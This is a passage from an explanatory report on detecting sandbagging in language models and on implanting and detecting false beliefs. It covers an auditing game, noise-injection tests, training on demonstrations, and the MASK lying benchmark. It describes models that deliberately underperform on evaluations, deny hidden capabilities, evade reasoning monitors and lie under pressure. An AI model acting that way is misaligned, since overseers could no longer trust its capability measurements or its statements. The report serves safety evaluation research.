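| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
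| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly at first and two at the end. Calling every model honest would have classified three correctly. After the first stage, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team's estimates were probably more extreme than its real opinions, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

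Cedar's written steps didn't reveal that it was hiding a capability. When asked without the password how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones and four chairs, it wrote out the items, noted that chairs were not instruments, and answered 8 because its list had eight entries. With the password, it correctly answered 11. The error looks like an ordinary mistake by a weaker model, and someone comparing Cedar's direct and step-by-step answers might well have found both wrong.

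The team had as much trouble with the honest models. Baobab used too many double negatives, which triggered the deception probes. Yew was a small, trusted model that looked large because it had extra layers that did nothing, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious. New prompts didn't help either, because many of them, including some unrelated to the task, raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' scores.

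Training worked much better. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on the task where Oak was sandbagging, but when the researchers did so later, Oak improved by about 35 points.

With the password, Oak improved by only 13 points on that task, so most of the 35-point gain can't have come from the ability that the password unlocked. A tester who took the whole gain as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability nearly threefold. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration.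 The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which would inflate the gains of both honest and dishonest models.

The game involved too few models to estimate how often any method succeeds. Both sandbaggers started from the same Llama model and learned through training to underperform. A model that has to reason about whether to hold back might leave more evidence in its written steps.

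### Adding noise to the network

Tice and colleagues had proposed a way to detect sandbagging without demonstrations. They added small random numbers to a network's weights, the values it learned in training. Random changes should rarely make an honest model better, but they might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagger hold back before they do much damage to the ability itself. The measure is an improvement ratio:

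improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

The experiment used 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns each. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were sandbagging. A simple classifier given only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not been trained on. When Mistral Large was given the developer's note warning against high scores, the best noise raised its score on 30 maths problems from 66.6% to 100%, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

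Factors unrelated to sandbagging can affect the ratio. It uses the best of about 500 scores, so luck alone will push it slightly above 1 for an honest model. The starting score also limits how high the ratio can go. A model that starts at 80% can't exceed 1.25, while one that starts at 10% could reach 10. A weak honest model can therefore have a higher ratio than a strong honest one.

Later results were weaker. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, but only for some random patterns. When Taylor and colleagues tried the method on Cedar and Oak after the game, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they performed well, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. The difference was statistically significant, but if the ratios are roughly normally distributed, the ratio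 from a sandbagged task would exceed the ratio from an honest task only about two times in three. By contrast, scores typically doubled in models that had simply been told to underperform. Noise may disrupt an instruction in the prompt more easily than a behavior trained into the network.

### How much a flag is worth

As with the scan for mismatched transcripts, most alarms will be false if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag, and a test flags 80% of them and 20% of honest models. Among 1,000 models, it flags 40 of the 50 sandbaggers and 190 of the 950 honest ones:

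40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

A flagged model is therefore a sandbagger about one time in six. An unflagged model has a 1.3% chance of being one (10 in 770), which is lower than before the test. With the rates reported for C³, where 67% of sandbaggers and 5% of other models are flagged, a flagged model would be a sandbagger about 41% of the time.

A second test can raise the 17% considerably, especially if it rarely flags honest models.

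| Follow-up test, also positive | Chance that the model sandbags |
|---|---|
| Flags 80% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models, independently of the first | 46% |
| Flags 80% of sandbaggers and 5% of honest models, independently of the first | 77% |
| Reacts to exactly the same features as the first | 17% |

Independent tests are hard to find. If a model writes strangely, the style may affect both a person reading its transcripts and a probe for deception, as happened with Baobab. A paraphrase test and a comparison of formal and casual questions could both be detecting ordinary sensitivity to wording.

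Asking a model whether it is hiding a capability is not a good follow-up test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An honest 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly confessed on three, and an 8-billion-parameter one on six. Cedar and two other password-locked models denied being password-locked. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected in adversarial tests.

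A better follow-up keeps the questions the same and varies the consequences of a high score, with several attempts in each condition. If accuracy falls only when a high score would have bad consequences for the model, lack of ability and sensitivity to wording are both poor explanations. Testing both direct and step-by-step answers would also show whether the model needs written reasoning to underperform deliberately. If it doesn't, accuracy should fall for both kinds of answer.

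Training on one correct demonstration could then show whether the model had the ability. The result is stronger evidence if the tester also trains honest models of similar ability the same way and compares the gains. A rise of 10 points would be weak evidence, since two honest models in the auditing game gained that much, but a rise of 40 points on a task where similar models gain 5 would be hard to explain without hidden ability.

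Testers who only want to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on correct demonstrations of the task, which raises a score that is too low whether or not the model was sandbagging. This is harder for open-ended research, where people may not be able to write perfect demonstrations. It may also be easier to restore the performance of password-locked models than that of a model that sandbags on its own.

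## Can the difference reveal a false belief?

Unlike a sandbagging model, which gives a wrong answer despite having the right one, a model with a false belief treats its wrong answer as right, so its written steps may start from the same mistake. When a model gets something wrong, testers often can't tell whether the cause is a false belief, a guess or a slip. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the false belief themselves, which is then called an implanted belief. They take a model that answers a question correctly, put a false claim into it, and test how far it then treats the claim as true.

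### Three ways to implant a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims spanning four levels of plausibility, usually one at a time and in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False event from before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
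| False event from after the training data ended | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |

The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective set. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the network links a subject to a new object, such as France to Rome instead of Paris. The third method was further training on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that all presented the claim as true. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

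A model that believes something should use that belief without being reminded of it. The researchers tested this with false claims, including one that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery (a causal question), and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out (a Fermi estimate, or rough calculation from assumptions). Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

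Prompted and trained models both used most of the claims in all three kinds of test, though less often in downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. Edited models mostly did not use them. The editing method, AlphaEdit, may have been at a disadvantage because it replaces single associations, so the researchers had to break each claim's several paragraphs of supporting detail into one-sentence edits.

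### Scrutiny and longer reasoning

The difference between prompting and training appeared when the researchers challenged the claims. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model prompted with the Kansas claim correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In a second test, the trained model was asked to find the error in a text containing the claim, and it questioned only whether a six-week abortion ban was in force. In a third test, another model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave in, while trained models usually held on to all but the least plausible claims and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

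A model trained on a false claim might only be pretending to believe it. To check, Slocum and colleagues told a model without that training to pretend that a claim was true. This model gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but much less often when told to examine its own reasoning. It also stopped pretending more readily than the trained models when a wrong answer could do real harm, at least for subtle claims and events from before the training data ended. So pretending doesn't explain the trained models' behaviour well.

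Evidence was more effective than argument at correcting the trained models' false claims. The models stopped making many of these claims after a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But false search results changed the untrained model's answers about as much on facts it had previously gotten right, so this doesn't show that implanted beliefs are weaker than ordinary ones.

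The test closest to a comparison of direct and procedural answers used Qwen3-32B and six of the claims. The researchers varied how much the model reasoned by changing the number of steps (from 0 to 30), the rigor they asked for, the time they told it to imagine thinking (from five seconds to a working day), and a fixed token budget. They also told it to question how reliable its own knowledge was. None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs, even at 1,200 tokens. In one response about cakes, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

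The model switched between the true and the false claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth if the false claim was egregious and to the falsehood if it was more plausible.

The 1,200-token limit is low compared with the thousands of tokens that Qwen3 models write on competition mathematics. The researchers stopped there because the model had begun to repeat itself. They suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so a model trained to question such beliefs might behave differently.

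### The inverse-cube law of gravity

According to Newton, the gravitational force between two masses is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The implanted version has r³ in place of r². If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one, so a single number shows which law a model has used.

The trained model used the false law when it answered physics questions. The law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

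The request for criticism included the hint that a model with false beliefs had written the text. A model with any doubt about the inverse-cube law might therefore have picked it as the most likely error. The hint alone isn't enough, since the Kansas model received it too and missed the false claim. A useful control would be to make the same request about a text that states the real law. If the gravity model called that law false too, it would probably be following the hint. If it found nothing wrong, it would evidently still have the real law available.

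Solving a problem and criticising a text are different tasks, so the gravity case doesn't show a divergence between direct and step-by-step answers. The six claims in the reasoning test didn't include gravity either. To look for a divergence, a researcher could ask the model by what factor gravity weakens when the distance doubles, repeating the question many times each with reasoning off and on. If the model usually answered 8 directly and 4 after written steps, reasoning would have led it back to the real law.

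Reasoning is more likely to do that if it reaches a fact the false law can't explain. When a force weakens as 1/rⁿ, the time a planet takes to complete a circular orbit grows as

T ∝ r^((n + 1)/2)

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The real law (n = 2) gives it a year of 1.524^1.5 ≈ 1.88 Earth years, which is the true figure and one the model has probably seen many times. The false law (n = 3) gives 1.524² ≈ 2.32. Written steps that compare this result with 1.88 could expose the false law, while steps that only apply the law would repeat the error. Even the comparison might fail, because a model can invent a reason for the mismatch. When the researchers pointed out conflicts between implanted claims and other facts, trained models often reconciled them.

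### What probes find

A model could act on a claim while representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes trained to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects. They applied the probes to pairs of statements, one giving the implanted claim and the other the truth. In both prompted and trained models, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

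Prompted models did well on this test even though their beliefs collapsed under scrutiny, so passing it is weak evidence of a deep belief. When the researchers added the warning about false training to the prompt and repeated the test, the probe results fell much further for prompted models than for trained ones.

They also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate true from false statements about these facts and 20 others they had not implanted, each time holding out one subject for testing. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

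A probe that picks out an implanted claim may be detecting something other than disbelief. The invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe responded partly to how unusual a statement seemed. A person can be sure that the platypus lays eggs and still find it odd. But the probe also responded to signs of hypothetical scenarios, which are closer to disbelief, and to signs of plain falsehood.

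The researchers also implanted true facts, which was a good control because a probe that only detected recent training would have misclassified them. When they left those facts out of the probe's training, the probe detected more of the false events dated before the end of the model's training data. A model capable enough to detect such traces might use them to work out which of its beliefs had been implanted. It is also risky to infer that a claim is the same as genuine knowledge because these probes miss it. They can find only simple linear differences, and the claim could differ in some other way.

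### Claims that a model believes on request

Training a new model for every false claim is expensive. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about many claims, with each document's claim in the tag before it, and tested the model on claims that were not in the training data.

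The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions it was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in the number of claims. The original model's rate was low partly because its responses almost always named the source of a claim when they went along with it.

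The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim. The model gave them up more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a method called the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the network's middle layers while it answered. The signal was strong in the original model and close to the level for true facts in the trained one. This suggests that the trained model wasn't silently rejecting the claim. But training also weakened the signal for false statements outside the tag, so the model may have become less sensitive to falsehood in general.

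In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never naming the prompt as its source, anywhere in its response. This raised the belief rate, but the model could have earned the reward by learning not to mention the source. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which limits any test that compares reasoning with answers. If training has penalised a model for writing down its doubts, a chain of thought that expresses none is poor evidence that the model has no doubts.

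### Edited facts and their consequences

Writing out steps leads some models to use a claim that has been implanted in them. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and asked questions whose answers depended on the edits. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The table gives the results for edits that reflect real changes like this one.

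| Editing method | Recalls the edited fact | Linked question, direct | Linked question, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

After an edit with MEND, the model nearly always recalled the implanted fact, the name of a new prime minister, but rarely used that fact to directly answer a question that depended on it. It used the fact more than twice as often when it wrote out the steps.

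The failures don't all mean the edits were shallow. The unedited model answered only a third of the linked questions directly, even though it could recall every separate fact. It may also have had a shortcut from the prime minister's title to his wife's name, and no such shortcut existed for the edited fact.

An edit can also damage the other fact in the chain, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the joint question separately. It also separates questions by whether the edited fact comes first or second.

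### Why deep false beliefs are harder to find

Comparing direct and step-by-step answers works best on false beliefs that reasoning can correct. A model with a shallow belief in the inverse-cube law might answer 8 directly and 4 after writing out the steps, while a model with a deep belief in it answers 8 both times.

Suppose a model has 30 shallow false beliefs and 70 deep ones, and that written steps correct 60% of the shallow ones and 5% of the deep ones. Comparing direct and step-by-step answers would then reveal 18 shallow beliefs and three or four deep ones. It would miss nearly 80 of the 100, and most of those would be deep beliefs, which survive scrutiny and so are likely to keep affecting what the model does.

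A difference between the direct and step-by-step answers can also come from missing computation or failed recall, so it doesn't prove that the model has a shallow false belief. Asking a question with the same structure about a different subject helps separate these explanations. For example, the electric force between two charges, like gravity, falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. If the model directly answers that the electric force falls by a factor of 4 but gravity by a factor of 8, it can do the calculation, and its mistake is about gravity.

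When both answers agree, the researcher needs evidence from outside the comparison. This could be a reliable source, or a consequence of the answer that conflicts with a well-known figure, such as the length of the Martian year. A second model is less useful if it learned from the same text, because it may have the same false belief.

### Falsehoods that a model doesn't believe

A model can also state a falsehood without believing it, for example because its instructions give it a reason to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by asking about the same claim in two ways. One prompt puts pressure on the model to state something false, perhaps in a press release or a grant proposal. The others ask about the claim neutrally. They define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intention that someone should accept it:

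- lie: S ≠ B
- inaccuracy: B ≠ T, where T is the truth

To find the model's belief, B, they ask the neutral question three times. If the claim has only two possible answers, they add two indirect questions about it, because a model guessing at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time but five only about 6% of the time. If a model's answers conflict, it counts as having no belief, and its statement under pressure doesn't count as a lie.

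| | Neutral question | Question under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | False answer | Same false answer |
| Lie | True answer | False answer |
| No settled belief | Answers vary | Any answer |

The first row applies when the pressure favours what the model already believes. A model with a false belief could also lie by saying something true, because the definition compares its statement only with its belief.

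Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies across 1,500 examples ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. The benchmark has no test for intent beyond what the scenarios imply, so in some of these cases the model may have been playing the role its instructions gave it. GPT-4o's later reports of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time.

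The gravity model shows a limit of this definition of belief. If it gave the inverse-cube law in answer to every neutral question, the benchmark would record that law as its belief. The benchmark would not detect that the model rejects the law when asked for a critical reading, because neutral questions don't prompt one.

A researcher can combine the two comparisons by asking the neutral question and the pressured one both directly and with written steps. If pressure changes the answer in both modes, the model doesn't need written reasoning to lie. If the neutral answers are false in both modes, a false belief is more likely than a lie.

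### Which answer does the model believe?

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always show which answer it believes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted what the models had learned. In one condition, the model answered from memory before seeing the document. In another, it saw the document immediately, with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge.

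In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question in the two conditions, but its reasoning was almost as similar as when the answer stayed the same. The similarity scores were 0.784 and 0.817, on a scale where unrelated questions scored 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki in both conditions as an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but then accepted a document describing him as a politician in one condition and rejected it in the other.

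The measure mostly reflects a text's topic, and adding "not" to a conclusion may hardly change its value. The models also received different instructions in different conditions. Still, the Seki example shows that a list of relevant facts can be consistent with either answer.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes something a belief, and they give different verdicts on the gravity model.

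Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. Believing that a bridge is closed means, roughly, being disposed to say so, to take another route, to feel surprised at seeing cars on it, and so on. Someone who has heard about the closure but keeps setting off towards the bridge has only some of these dispositions. Schwitzgebel calls such cases in-between believing, and holds that whether the person believes the bridge is closed need not have a yes-or-no answer.

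The gravity model is a good candidate for an in-between case. It uses the false law to calculate and draw conclusions, but it doesn't defend the law when asked to look for errors. On this account, neither a direct answer nor a step-by-step one is the model's real opinion, because each shows only one of its many dispositions.

Critics of dispositional accounts point out that a perfect pretender would have the same outward dispositions as a believer. Schwitzgebel can reply that his pattern of dispositions includes thoughts and feelings, and that most pretenders would behave differently in some situation, as the model told to pretend did when a wrong answer could cause harm. But it is unclear whether a language model has feelings, and a tester can try only a few situations. If a pretender stopped pretending only in a situation the tester hadn't tried, the tester would count it as a believer.

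Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that a mind can have information available for some purposes and not for others. For example, most people struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt", though they recognise "dreamt" at once. Elga and Rayo would list which information is available to someone for which purpose, instead of listing what the person believes. This approach suits facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly, and it also describes the gravity model well.

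| Purpose | Law available to the gravity model |
|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Inverse cube |
| Estimating the chance of finding planets | Inverse cube |
| Finding errors in a text | Inverse square |

Both laws then count as part of what the model believes, each for its own purposes. But any set of answers fits a table like this if someone divides the purposes finely enough. Even random guesses would fit a table with one row for each question. The table is informative only if it predicts answers to new questions. This one predicts that the model would mark the inverse-cube law wrong in a student's homework and then use the same law to calculate an orbit. If the model didn't do this, the rows would only be describing individual prompts.

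Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein wrote about language models specifically, and asked when something inside a network deserves to be called a belief. In 2024 they proposed four conditions, which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth
- coherence: it respects logic, so it does not rate a claim and its denial both as true
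- uniformity: it marks truth in the same way across different subjects
- use: the model relies on it when it produces answers

The probes give mixed evidence about the gravity model. The first kind worked on several sets of ordinary facts, which supports accuracy and uniformity, but it was less likely to classify egregious claims as true. The stricter kind found a direction in a smaller model's activations that classified egregious claims as false and still worked on other subjects, which counts against belief in the inverse-cube law. Neither experiment tested use, because the researchers didn't change these representations to see whether the answers to physics problems changed.

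Requiring use could also cause a problem for this account. If a network contains several mechanisms that work in parallel, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, one representation might guide calculation and another might guide criticism. Both could meet the four conditions reasonably well while representing different laws of gravity as true, and the conditions don't determine which would be the belief. A researcher could test this by pushing the activations along each representation's direction in turn, both while the model calculates and while it criticises. If one direction changed only the calculations and the other only the criticisms, the model would have no single representation of which law is true.
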